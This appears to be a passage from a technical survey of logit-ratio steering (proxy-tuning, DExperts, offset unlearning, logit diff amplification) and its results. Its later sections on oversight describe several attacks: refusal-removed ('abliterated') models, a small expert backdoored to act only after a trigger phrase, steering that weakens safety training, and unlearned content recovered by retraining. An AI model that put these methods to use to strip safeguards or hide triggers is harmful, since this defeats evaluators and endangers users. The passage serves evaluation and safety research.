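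On TruthfulQA, many of the words whose probability rose most conveyed tone and caution. They include *There*, typically in "There is no scientific", *common* in "is a common myth" and *provide* in "I cannot provide". In the steered model's arithmetic solutions, steering raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on average to the left of the equals sign, where the model selects what to calculate, and by 0.056 to the right, where only one answer is correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that chat tuning affects reasoning and style more than knowledge.

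The arithmetic comparison supports this only weakly. Once a model has written "16 − 3 =", even an untuned model probably gives 13 a high probability, which leaves little room for steering to raise it. A better test of knowledge would use names and dates in answers where the untuned model was unsure.

Liu and colleagues also varied the strength α between 0.2 and 2.0 on TruthfulQA. Answers became steadily more truthful as α rose, but they were most informative at 0.4. They suggest this is because stronger steering makes the model more likely to decline to answer. A user who wants informative answers would therefore choose a lower strength than one who wants to avoid false statements.

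### Adding recent facts to GPT-3.5

One proxy-tuning experiment tested whether steering can add new knowledge to GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021. Liu and colleagues used 3,531 multiple-choice questions based on news published between June 2022 and December 2023. They retrieved ten articles for each question and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the articles.

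The training raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Applying the resulting ratio to GPT-3.5 raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. This improvement is statistically significant, and the steered model did much better than the small expert, but only about a quarter of the small model's gain carried over. The gain would probably be smaller in real use, since nobody could collect articles in advance for the exact questions users will ask. The experiment also needed only one letter per answer, whereas to write the right name in a sentence about a recent event, the model would have to choose the correct token several times in a row.

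### Larger pretraining compared with larger fine-tuning

In their main experiment, Mitchell and colleagues compared the mixed models with the small and large fine-tuned models, a comparison that most other studies do not emphasize. They placed the mixed models on a scale where the small fine-tuned model scored 0 and the large one scored 1. They tested two versions of Llama and the Falcon family on 256 prompts from everyday dialogues and 256 from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. As in the truncation test, GPT-4 graded each answer for factual errors and helpfulness.

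Steering a large pretrained model with a small pair achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy, averaged over the models and prompts, but a smaller share of the improvement in helpfulness. Applying a large pair to a small pretrained model improved helpfulness more than factual accuracy. The results fit the view that models learn most facts in pretraining and that larger models learn more from fine-tuning about how to satisfy a user.

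The 70% figure is less exact than it looks. No tuned version of the largest model in the first Llama family, which has 65 billion parameters, was available, so a tuned 33-billion-parameter model took its place. This may make steering the 65-billion model look better than it should. GPT-4's error counts are also imprecise. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 61% of 100 answers, but it marked about half of the answers as containing an error, and two judges guessing at random at that rate would agree about 50% of the time. GPT-4 was right in most of the disagreements that Mitchell and colleagues examined, but they did not similarly check the helpfulness scores.

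The same experiments show that steering need not be slow. When the small expert drafted eight tokens at a time, the steered 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model ran almost 2.5 times as fast on the forum questions, at 15.1 tokens a second. The directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model generated 9.3 tokens a second without drafting. Drafts of 16 tokens were slower than drafts of eight because more of the drafted tokens were discarded. A directly tuned model can use drafting too, and the steered model would lose its speed advantage if both did.

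### Long reasoning from a very small expert

Later experiments tested *long reasoning*, in which a model writes thousands of tokens, checks its work and abandons approaches that fail. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) steered the pretrained 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with two models of 1.5 billion weights each. They call the method ThinkLogit. DeepSeek had trained the small expert to imitate about 800,000 solutions from its large reasoning model R1. It had also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model in the same way, so the steered model can be compared directly with a trained one of the same size. The scores are average accuracy over eight attempts at each problem, or the pass rate for code.

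| Test | 1.5-billion expert alone | 32 billion, untuned | 32 billion, steered | 32 billion, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
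| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |
| Mean | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 60.2 |

The steered model beat both the untuned large model and the small expert on every test. Its margin over the expert was only one correct attempt in 240 on AIME 2025, but between 6 and 18 points on the other tests. This is a good result given that the expert has less than a twentieth of the large model's weights. Still, steering closed only 30% of the gap between the untuned large model and one given the same training as the expert. A different team had tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 selected solutions, and that model averaged 51.7, well above the steered one. Someone with the large model's weights and enough hardware would do better to train it briefly than to steer it.

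Zhang and colleagues also tried to make a large model reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, or by placing an example of long reasoning in the prompt. Both methods produced longer answers, but accuracy was generally lower than with steering and sometimes lower than with no intervention, so length alone does not explain the gain from steering. Words associated with checking and changing course became much more frequent under steering, which suggests that the small pair leads the large model to revise its reasoning as well as write more.

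With a larger pair, whose expert had 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, accuracy rose from 22.5% to 35.8% on AIME 2024 and from 62.2% to 69.9% on AMC 2023. The larger pair closed about two thirds of the gap, compared with a quarter for the smaller pair. But Zhang and colleagues do not report the 7-billion expert's own scores, so the benefit of adding the 32-billion model is unknown.

In another experiment, the small expert learned to prefer the correct solution in 10,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. The large model was right in some pairs and the small model in others, so the training concentrated on cases where the two disagreed. This raised the overall mean to 43.5, but the programming score fell from 54.1 to 52.4, probably because all the pairs were about mathematics.

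In tests of alternative training methods, a better small expert did not always give better steering. Fine-tuning the expert on its own correct solutions made it better at solving problems, but the steered model's accuracy on AMC 2023 dropped from 62.2% to 55.6%. When all the training pairs came from the small model, accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 63.7% for pairs that contrasted the two models' outputs.

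Zhang and colleagues also used experts trained by reinforcement learning. One raised the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model's score by 2.9 points on both AIME tests. Another raised the directly tuned 32-billion-parameter model's scores by 1.7 and 2.9 points. All four resulting scores exceed the small expert's own. However, each gain is only four to seven more correct attempts out of 240, so its size is uncertain.

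The steered model failed on some problems. In one, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and the model had to find which stack sizes are winning. It correctly worked out that 21 is a winning size, then listed it among the losing ones. This mistake obscured the regular pattern in its results, so it went back to working through the sizes one by one. In another problem, it lacked the key geometric idea and repeatedly derived the same conditions for more than 1,000 tokens of text before guessing. A small reasoning expert can make the large model keep searching without supplying the idea it needs to solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest lowering the steering strength when the text starts to repeat itself.

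### Other model families

Steering across model families requires a way to match the vocabularies. In an earlier version of the ThinkLogit paper, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) paired each Llama token with the most similarly spelled Qwen token. They then steered an instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen pair. They left the first 100 tokens of each answer unsteered because steering from the start often caused repetition. Accuracy on AMC 2023 rose from 53.8% to 55.8%, while the small expert alone scored 51.6%. In the 2026 version, the same method improved a 32-billion-parameter EXAONE model by 25.9 points on MATH-500, so the benefit varies greatly between large models.

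*Logit Grafting* also reports a transfer between families, in which a pair of 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models raised the accuracy of an 8-billion Llama 3 model on school arithmetic by 15%. Within the Qwen family, steering a 7-billion pretrained model with a 1.5-billion pair recovered 84% to 92% of the gap to the directly tuned 7-billion model on mathematics tests, much more than ThinkLogit recovered with an expert of the same size. One likely reason is that the large model here is less than five times the size of the small ones, while in ThinkLogit it is 21 times their size.

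The steered 7-billion-parameter model outperformed the 1.5-billion-parameter expert "in several settings", which implies that it did not in others. In those other settings, the small expert alone would have done at least as well with a fraction of the compute.

Steering changed 4% to 13% of the tokens in these experiments, compared with 13.5% to 24.6% for chat tuning on Llama 2. Changing a small share of tokens can have a large effect on reasoning. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) describes a different method, in which an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model writes about 8% of the tokens in a solution, at the positions where its predictions differ most from those of a 0.6-billion-parameter pretrained model. The small model writes the rest and recovers most of the larger model's reasoning ability. If so few tokens matter, a pair of small models that gets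 them wrong can also do a lot of damage to reasoning.

### A test by researchers with a rival method

Most of these results come from the people who proposed the method. *CoSteer* (2026) compares proxy-tuning with a method for personalised writing, and proxy-tuning does much less well there. The large model was an already instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and the small expert was a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on personal data. The tasks were to write abstracts, product reviews and longer posts as a particular user would. The table gives METEOR scores, which measure how closely a text matches the one the user wrote.

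| Task | Large model, unsteered | Small expert alone | Proxy-tuning | CoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 25.56 | 27.00 | 25.95 | 28.20 |
| Reviews | 17.71 | 20.23 | 16.79 | 20.36 |
| Longer posts | 21.49 | 19.35 | 21.38 | 22.84 |

Proxy-tuning barely changed the large model's score on two tasks and lowered it on the third. Across all three tasks and three measures of overlap, the steered model averaged 23.2, the same as the unsteered large model and slightly below the small expert's 23.3. A large model with instruction tuning already produces usable replies, so it is harder to improve by steering than the untuned Llama 2 models, which rarely did.

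CoSteer instead runs one small model twice, with and without the user's earlier writing in the prompt, and divides the two sets of probabilities. Its outputs averaged 25.0 for overlap with a reference text. Part of the advantage comes from an extra term that pushes the output further from the large model's own predictions, since removing it lowered the average to 23.7. The higher score may therefore reflect stronger steering as much as a better ratio. Overlap with a single reference text is also a crude measure of personal style, and researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than its competitors.

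The same paper tests newer Qwen3 models, using CoSteer's method to steer a 32-billion-parameter model with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The large model had to follow stated preferences, such as being concise or uplifting, without seeing them. Its scores, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, changed by less than 0.01 for all four preferences. The researchers think their method limits such a small model's influence by design. Steering an 8-billion Llama model with a 1-billion helper raised all four scores by 0.10 to 0.19.

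### How much steering adds to the small expert

Measuring the gap to the directly tuned large model from the small expert, instead of from the untuned large model, gives a stricter comparison. The table shows how much of that gap steering closed.

| Training imitated | Large model and pair | Test | Share of the difference made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers to trivia | 70 billion, 7 billion | TriviaQA | 95% |
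| Chat | 70 billion, 7 billion | AlpacaFarm | 70% |
| Chat | Llama and Falcon families | Factual accuracy | nearly 70% |
| Arithmetic solutions | 70 billion, 7 billion | GSM | 49% |
| Long reasoning | 32 billion, 1.5 billion | Mean of six tests | 35% |
| Chat | 70 billion, 7 billion | GSM | 31% |
| Chat | 70 billion, 7 billion | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 27% |
| Code | 70 billion, 7 billion | CodexEval | 9% |
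| Code | 70 billion, 7 billion | DS-1000 | less than 0% |

Steering worked best where the large model already had the knowledge and training mainly taught it how to reply. It worked worst on code, where most of what the model had to learn was in the training, and a larger model would have learned more of it. Both results are consistent with what we would expect from the transfer condition. Results on mathematics fell in between, perhaps because training brings out methods the large model already knows but also teaches it when to use them, and the right choice of method can differ between a small model and a large one.

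The difference in size between the expert and the large model also matters. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and a 13-billion-parameter large model, Liu and colleagues found that steering improved on the expert by 0.1 points on trivia and by less than 4 on every other test. At these sizes, Fan and colleagues found an average improvement over the expert of 0.3 points at a fixed strength, and He and colleagues found none. Such small improvements make it hard to justify running three models instead of one. With a 70-billion-parameter large model, steering improved on the expert by 6.9 points on trivia and by up to 13.3 on arithmetic, so it is most useful when the large model is many times the size of the expert and knows things that the expert does not.

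## Uses in making models safer and in testing them

Some uses of the method aim to make a large model less likely to write something, such as an insult, a private fact or an answer to a harmful request. For these uses, how rarely the model fails matters as well as how closely it matches a directly tuned one. Related techniques use the difference between two versions of a model to find rare failures or to estimate how often they happen.

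### Reducing toxic text

In the 2021 DExperts experiments, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) with pairs of models of the same size and with pairs of smaller models, with 355 million or 124 million weights each. They trained the expert on civil online comments and the anti-expert on abusive ones. They then took 10,000 harmless openings and generated 25 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long, at a steering strength of 2.0. A classifier called Perspective scored each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. They measured fluency by perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model (lower is better) and diversity by the share of distinct two-word sequences.

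| Model | Average of the highest toxicity scores | Openings with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained further on mild web text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.84 |
| Steered, pair of 124 million | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.82 |
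| Steered, pair of 355 million | 0.307 | 12.5% | 32.5 | 0.84 |
| Steered, pair of 774 million | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The non-toxic expert was barely better than unsteered GPT-2 when it wrote the text itself, but pairing it with an anti-expert cut the share to 12.8%. This is probably because most ordinary text is already civil, so a model trained on civil comments learns little about what to avoid, and the abusive comments supply that information. The smallest pair reduced toxicity slightly more than the largest, but its text was somewhat less fluent.

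Steering matched GeDi with only about 650 toxic comments, which took roughly three minutes of training on one graphics processor. It also worked on GPT-3 Ada using the top 100 token scores, reducing the share of openings with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

Before applying the expert ratio, Liu and colleagues also kept only the large model's most probable tokens, just enough to cover 90% of its probability. This prevented a large ratio from boosting tokens that the large model had given a very low probability.

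The improvement was smaller in human ratings than in the classifier's scores. Raters compared pairs of continuations for 120 openings. They judged the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's 10 percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic, and found the two equally fluent. The gap may be this small partly because single continuations from either model are seldom toxic. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, the 52.0% in the table would correspond to about 2.9% of continuations, and the 12.8% to about 0.55%. That would be a fivefold reduction, but it would still leave about 5,500 toxic texts in every million. Classifiers of this kind also tend to overestimate toxicity in texts that mention minority groups.

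GPT-2 is a weak model by current standards, but proxy-tuning also reduced toxicity in Llama 2, as the ToxiGen results showed.

### Offset unlearning

The *forget set* contains the texts that a model should unlearn, and the *retain set* contains the texts whose content it should keep. Ideally, researchers compare the resulting model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, start with two identical copies of a small model, so every expert ratio is 1. They then train one copy and freeze the other, along with the large model. As in Consistent Proxy Tuning, the training loss depends on the combined prediction of all three models. One version, gradient ascent, lowers the combined probability of the answers in the forget set. Another, data relabelling, raises the probability of replies such as "I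 don't have that information."

Huang and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Since no model could already know about these people, they first taught the facts to a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, then tried to remove the facts about 10 of the authors using a pair of 7-billion-weight models. They adjusted the training so that every method scored about the same on the forget set, the questions about those 10 authors, as a model retrained without them. The table shows how much of the wording of the correct answers appeared in the models' replies.

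| Model | Authors to forget | Other invented authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.6 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Retrained without the 10 authors | 38.9 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| Large model tuned by gradient ascent | 38.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 |
| Large model steered, gradient ascent | 38.6 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 |

Steering preserved knowledge of real people better than direct tuning did. But the steered model scored almost the same on the invented authors it should forget (38.6) as on the 190 it should remember (41.0). The small model had apparently learned to suppress facts about invented authors in general.

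Data relabelling scored better (72.4) on the authors the model was meant to remember, but it hid the answers the model was meant to forget more than it removed them. The steered model's replies no longer matched those correct answers, but the model still gave the correct answers' tokens an average probability of 91.5%, down from 98.3%. Direct tuning on relabelled data had almost the same result, so this weakness comes from the training objective rather than steering.

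### Subtracting a model that remembers

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, use only one small model, which they call the assistant. They train it to *remember* the forget set and to give every token the same probability in other contexts. The new logits are

s_L − α × (the assistant's logits)

Subtracting the assistant's logits makes an answer less likely if the assistant has memorized it. If the assistant's prediction is uniform, the subtraction lowers every logit by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The method is the inverted ratio with a uniform distribution in place of the small baseline.

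Training a model to predict the forget set avoids a common problem in unlearning. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because a model can always make the forgotten answer less likely, and its outputs may turn into nonsense. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a model trained to forget Isaac Newton repeated the word "Christmas" even when asked about Aristotle.

Ji and colleagues built the assistant from the first 8 of the large model's 32 layers and trained about 20 million added weights. On TOFU they measured *forget quality*, the p-value of a test for differences from the retrained model, where a value above 0.05 means no significant difference was found. When they made a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model forget 20 invented authors, forget quality was 0.48 and the benchmark's combined score for retained knowledge stayed at 0.62. They describe this as no loss of utility, but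 the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers about the remaining invented authors fell from 98.2 to 85.9, so the combined score does not reflect all the damage.

The result depended heavily on the training data. Without paraphrases of the forget set, the assistant learned particular wordings, and forget quality dropped to 0.000000001. Ji and colleagues also tried training the assistant the way offset unlearning does, with three different objectives. None came close to passing the test when there were 10 or 20 authors to remove. So a model can match the retrained model's overlap score, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, and still have clearly different probabilities.

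To test the method on copyrighted text, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on Harry Potter excerpts and then suppressed that text. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed at about 66.9%. By one measure, the overlap between the model's continuations and the book fell to 4.6, below the 9.0 it scored before fine-tuning, so suppression can do more than restore the model's earlier behaviour.

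### Two small models, with and without the content

Later methods use two small models again. In *UCD*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025) fine-tune one small model on the forget set and another on the retain set, then multiply the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the retain model's probabilities to the forget model's. They prove that this reproduces the retrained model exactly if the difference between the small models' log-probabilities is proportional to the difference between those of the large model and its retrained version. This is close to the transfer condition, but it allows the two differences to vary in size by a constant factor, which the strength α corrects.

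On a test with BBC news articles, Suriyakumar and colleagues steered a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model with a pair of 7-billion-weight models. The steered model scored 36.4 on questions about the forgotten articles and 43.9 on questions about the retained ones, compared with 38.1 and 46.2 for the retrained model. The best competing method that changed the weights scored 28.8 and 34.3, so it forgot too much about both sets of articles. Suriyakumar and colleagues report results for the best of four steering strengths, which somewhat favours their method.

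In *Divergence Decoding*, Merchant and Levy (2026) get good results with much smaller models, of about 1 billion weights. For TOFU, they train one small model on the forget and retain sets together and the other on the retain set alone. If each model were trained on only one of the sets, the two would also differ because one had more training, since the retain set is about nine times as large as the forget set.

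They also tried replacing the small neural networks with simple tables of three-word sequences. The tables did surprisingly well on some of the news questions, mostly those worded much like the articles, but failed almost completely on TOFU. Blocking memorised sentences evidently takes a much simpler model than blocking a fact that can appear in many forms.

Merchant and Levy found that a strength of about 1.5 came closest to retraining. A higher strength can do harm even if the model stays fluent. Their example is a trading strategy tested on data from before the 2008 financial crisis. The model's output should not reflect knowledge of the crisis, but it should still assign some probability to a recession. If a reasonable forecast at the time was 20%, too much suppression would push the model's estimate below that and make the strategy look safer than it was.

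They compare the ratio of the two small models to an importance weight that adjusts samples from the large model, but the ratio has the mismatched denominator described earlier.

### Whether the suppression lasts

Huang and colleagues' own tests show that the content is still in the large model. They asked what genre Hina Ameen, an invented author, mainly writes in. The steered model was supposed to have forgotten the correct answer, geology. At a steering strength of 1 it answered "mythology", but at 0.5 and 0.2 it answered geology again. At 5 it wrote gibberish.

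They cite privacy as an advantage because their method, unlike some alternatives, doesn't keep a list of secrets in the prompt. This is true of the small models, but the large model's weights still contain the secrets. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists reversibility as an advantage of such methods and notes that they leave the underlying parameters intact. That helps a company that may need to undo a change, but it is a drawback if the law requires the company to erase someone's data.

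Merchant and Levy offer a partial remedy. They fine-tune the large model to imitate its own steered output on the forget set, a process called distillation, and then discard the small models. The distilled model kept most of the benefit and outperformed earlier methods that change the weights. It did as well as the retrained model when Merchant and Levy sampled many answers to each TOFU question to see whether forgotten facts would leak out. Repeated rounds of removal didn't noticeably damage it.

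Repeated sampling doesn't show what happens if someone trains the model again. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a retraining test on versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Other methods had removed hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from these models by changing their weights. After a modest amount of retraining, accuracy on the forgotten material rose by 27 percentage points for one well-known method, RMU, and by 30 for a variant of it. Moving the suppression into the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that it will last, and a distilled model would need to pass the same test.

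### Adjusting helpfulness and harmlessness while the model runs

A request such as "How can I steal my neighbor's guitars?" sets two aims of chat training against each other, because a helpful answer would be a harmful one. Ordinary fine-tuning fixes the balance between them in the weights. Mitchell and colleagues showed that emulated fine-tuning can leave it adjustable. They fine-tuned one 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model only on examples of helpfulness and another only on examples of harmlessness, then combined both with the pretrained model of the same size:

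q(v) ∝ p_L(v) × (p_help(v)/p−(v))^λ × (p_safe(v)/p−(v))^(1−λ)

At λ = 1 only the helpfulness ratio applies, and at λ = 0 only the harmlessness ratio does. Suppose a reply to the guitar question begins with either *Sure* or *Sorry*, and the large model gives them equal probability. If training for helpfulness multiplied the odds of *Sure* by 9 and training for harmlessness divided them by 4, the steered model begins with *Sure* 90% of the time at λ = 1 and 20% of the time at λ = 0. At λ = 0.5 the odds are multiplied by the square root of 9/4, or 1.5, so the model begins with *Sure* 60% of the time.

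Mitchell and colleagues varied λ and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Helpfulness and the share of harmful answers changed smoothly together. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter pretrained model with the 70-billion-parameter one, while keeping the same small experts, gave more helpful answers for the same amount of harm. This required no training beyond that of the two small models. The experiment didn't include models trained directly for each balance, so it doesn't show how much the shortcut loses compared with direct training.

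The same λ applies to every request unless some other program changes it. Raising it to get fuller answers about cooking also makes the model more likely to help with theft. The harmlessness ratio also reflects only the dangers that a 7-billion-parameter model can detect. If the small expert doesn't detect the danger in a request, the ratio stays close to 1, while the larger model may be able to give a useful answer.

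### Amplifying a difference to expose rare behaviour

A developer who has just fine-tuned a model may want to know whether the training introduced any unwanted behaviour. Something that happens once in a million answers will probably not appear in testing, but it will appear after release if the model has enough users. *Logit diff amplification*, which Aranguri and McGrath of the research company Goodfire proposed in 2025, makes such behaviour more common during testing. As Pernice and Aranguri (2026) explain in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, it extrapolates beyond the model being tested, in the direction leading away from another version of it. With the versions before and after training, this means sampling from

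p_after(v) × (p_after(v)/p_before(v))^α, normalised

Suppose training raised the probability of a harmful token from 0.00001 to 0.0001 and left the other tokens almost unchanged. Each unit of α multiplies the harmful token's score by 10, so its probability is about 0.1% at α = 1, 1% at α = 2 and 9% at α = 3. At α = 3, a tester might see it within a dozen samples instead of 10,000.

Amplification can only reveal behaviour that the training made more likely. A rare fault that was equally common before training has a ratio of 1, so it stays rare. High strengths also amplify errors in the probabilities of rare tokens, so some of the behaviour that appears may be an artefact. Testers can't tell from seeing a behaviour in the amplified model how often it occurs in the real one.

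### Estimating how often a failure occurs

Pernice and Aranguri address that last problem by interpolating between two models instead of extrapolating beyond them. They wanted to estimate how often Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, complies with harmful requests that it almost always refuses. The other model was an "abliterated" version of it, altered to remove the internal feature associated with refusal. They mixed the two models' logits at every token:

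α × (original logits) + (1 − α) × (abliterated logits)

At α = 0 this is the abliterated model, which complies often, and at α = 1 it is the original. In between, they found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly along a straight line, as long as the rate is below about 50%. The procedure uses this in three steps:

1. Starting from α = 0.95, lower α in steps of 0.05 and draw 10 answers at each step, until at least half of them comply.
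2. Go back up towards α = 1, drawing between 13 and 100 answers at each step, until none comply.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the compliance rates and extend it to α = 1.

A simple case gives some reason to expect a straight line. If a single choice between two tokens decided whether the model complied, the log-odds of compliance would change in exact proportion to α, and for small probabilities the log-odds nearly equal the log-probability. Real answers involve many choices, so the line is only an empirical regularity, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold in other settings.

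One test of the method used standard harmful requests with which the original model had not complied in 100 attempts. In 100,000 attempts, the original model complied at least once with some of these requests and never with the others. The method told these two groups apart as well as ordinary sampling from the original model did, while needing up to 30 times fewer answers.

The figure of 30 therefore measures how well the method ranks requests by risk, not how close the predicted rates are to the true ones. Extrapolation can magnify small errors. Suppose the compliance rate is 40% at α = 0.5 and 4% at α = 0.7. A line through these points predicts 0.13% at α = 1. If the tester happens to see two compliant answers in 100 at α = 0.7 instead of four, the prediction drops to 0.02%. Fitting more points reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

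Pernice and Aranguri also used importance sampling, with the abliterated model as the proposal and the original model as the target. This estimate converges to the true rate, which the straight line is not guaranteed to do. But for the same number of answers, it separated the two groups less well, and self-normalising the weights made it worse. A few answers can dominate the average, as in other weighted samples of whole texts.

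The abliterated model may also be a poor proposal. Pernice and Aranguri cite 2026 work by Angell and colleagues in which importance sampling with an optimised proposal needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

### Sampling failures in order to train them away

Reinforcement learning has a related difficulty. A model learns to avoid a bad answer mainly by producing one and receiving a low reward, so as bad answers become rare, the training signal against them fades. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to seek out the remaining failures. Their target distribution is an exponential tilt towards low reward:

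target(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(−β × reward(y))

Here p is the model in training. If a bad answer has probability 0.001 under p and the exponential factor is 100 times as large for it as for any other answer, its probability under the target is about 9%. The second model learns to approximate this target and serves as the proposal distribution. Self-normalised importance weights correct for the approximation error. Training then lowers the probability of the sampled bad answers under p, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

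In a small demonstration, a compact GPT-2 completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of swear words exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first, then almost stopped reducing it. The new method kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. Its training steps each need about twice as many samples, so they gave it half as many updates to keep the comparison fair.

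Zhao and colleagues' method and Pernice and Aranguri's comparison use real importance weights, unlike toxicity steering, the unlearning rules, the helpfulness mix and logit diff amplification. But Zhao and colleagues' weights correct only the search for failures. The reward model defines what counts as a failure, so the search will tend to miss harmful answers that the reward model scores highly.

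### Limits for oversight

Steering protects users only while the rule is running. Anyone who obtains the large model's weights can run it without the small pair, and accidentally resetting α to 0 has the same effect. Steering is therefore better suited to a service whose operator controls every step than to a model that others can download.

Evaluators also learn little about the steered system's safety by testing the large model alone. The output depends on all three models and the steering strength, and replacing the small pair changes the behaviour without changing the large model's weights. Evaluators would need to test the exact combination in use and repeat the tests whenever any part of it changed.

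Whoever supplies the small models can strongly influence the large model's output. A small expert could match its baseline on every test prompt and differ only after a particular phrase, so the ratio would look harmless until that phrase appeared. The same method can also weaken a large model's safety training. However, unlike direct fine-tuning, it lets the operator record the ratio at every token, so auditors can see where and how strongly the small models changed the probabilities.

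Outside researchers may be unable to apply the rule. In 2024 Huang and colleagues noted that the providers of models such as GPT-4 were beginning to restrict access to the full token scores it needs. Suppressing tokens takes fewer scores than promoting them, since it mainly needs scores for tokens that the large model is likely to write. This may be why the top 100 scores were enough to make GPT-3 less toxic. A short list is much less useful for promoting a safe reply that the model is unlikely to write, because the reply's tokens may not be on the list.
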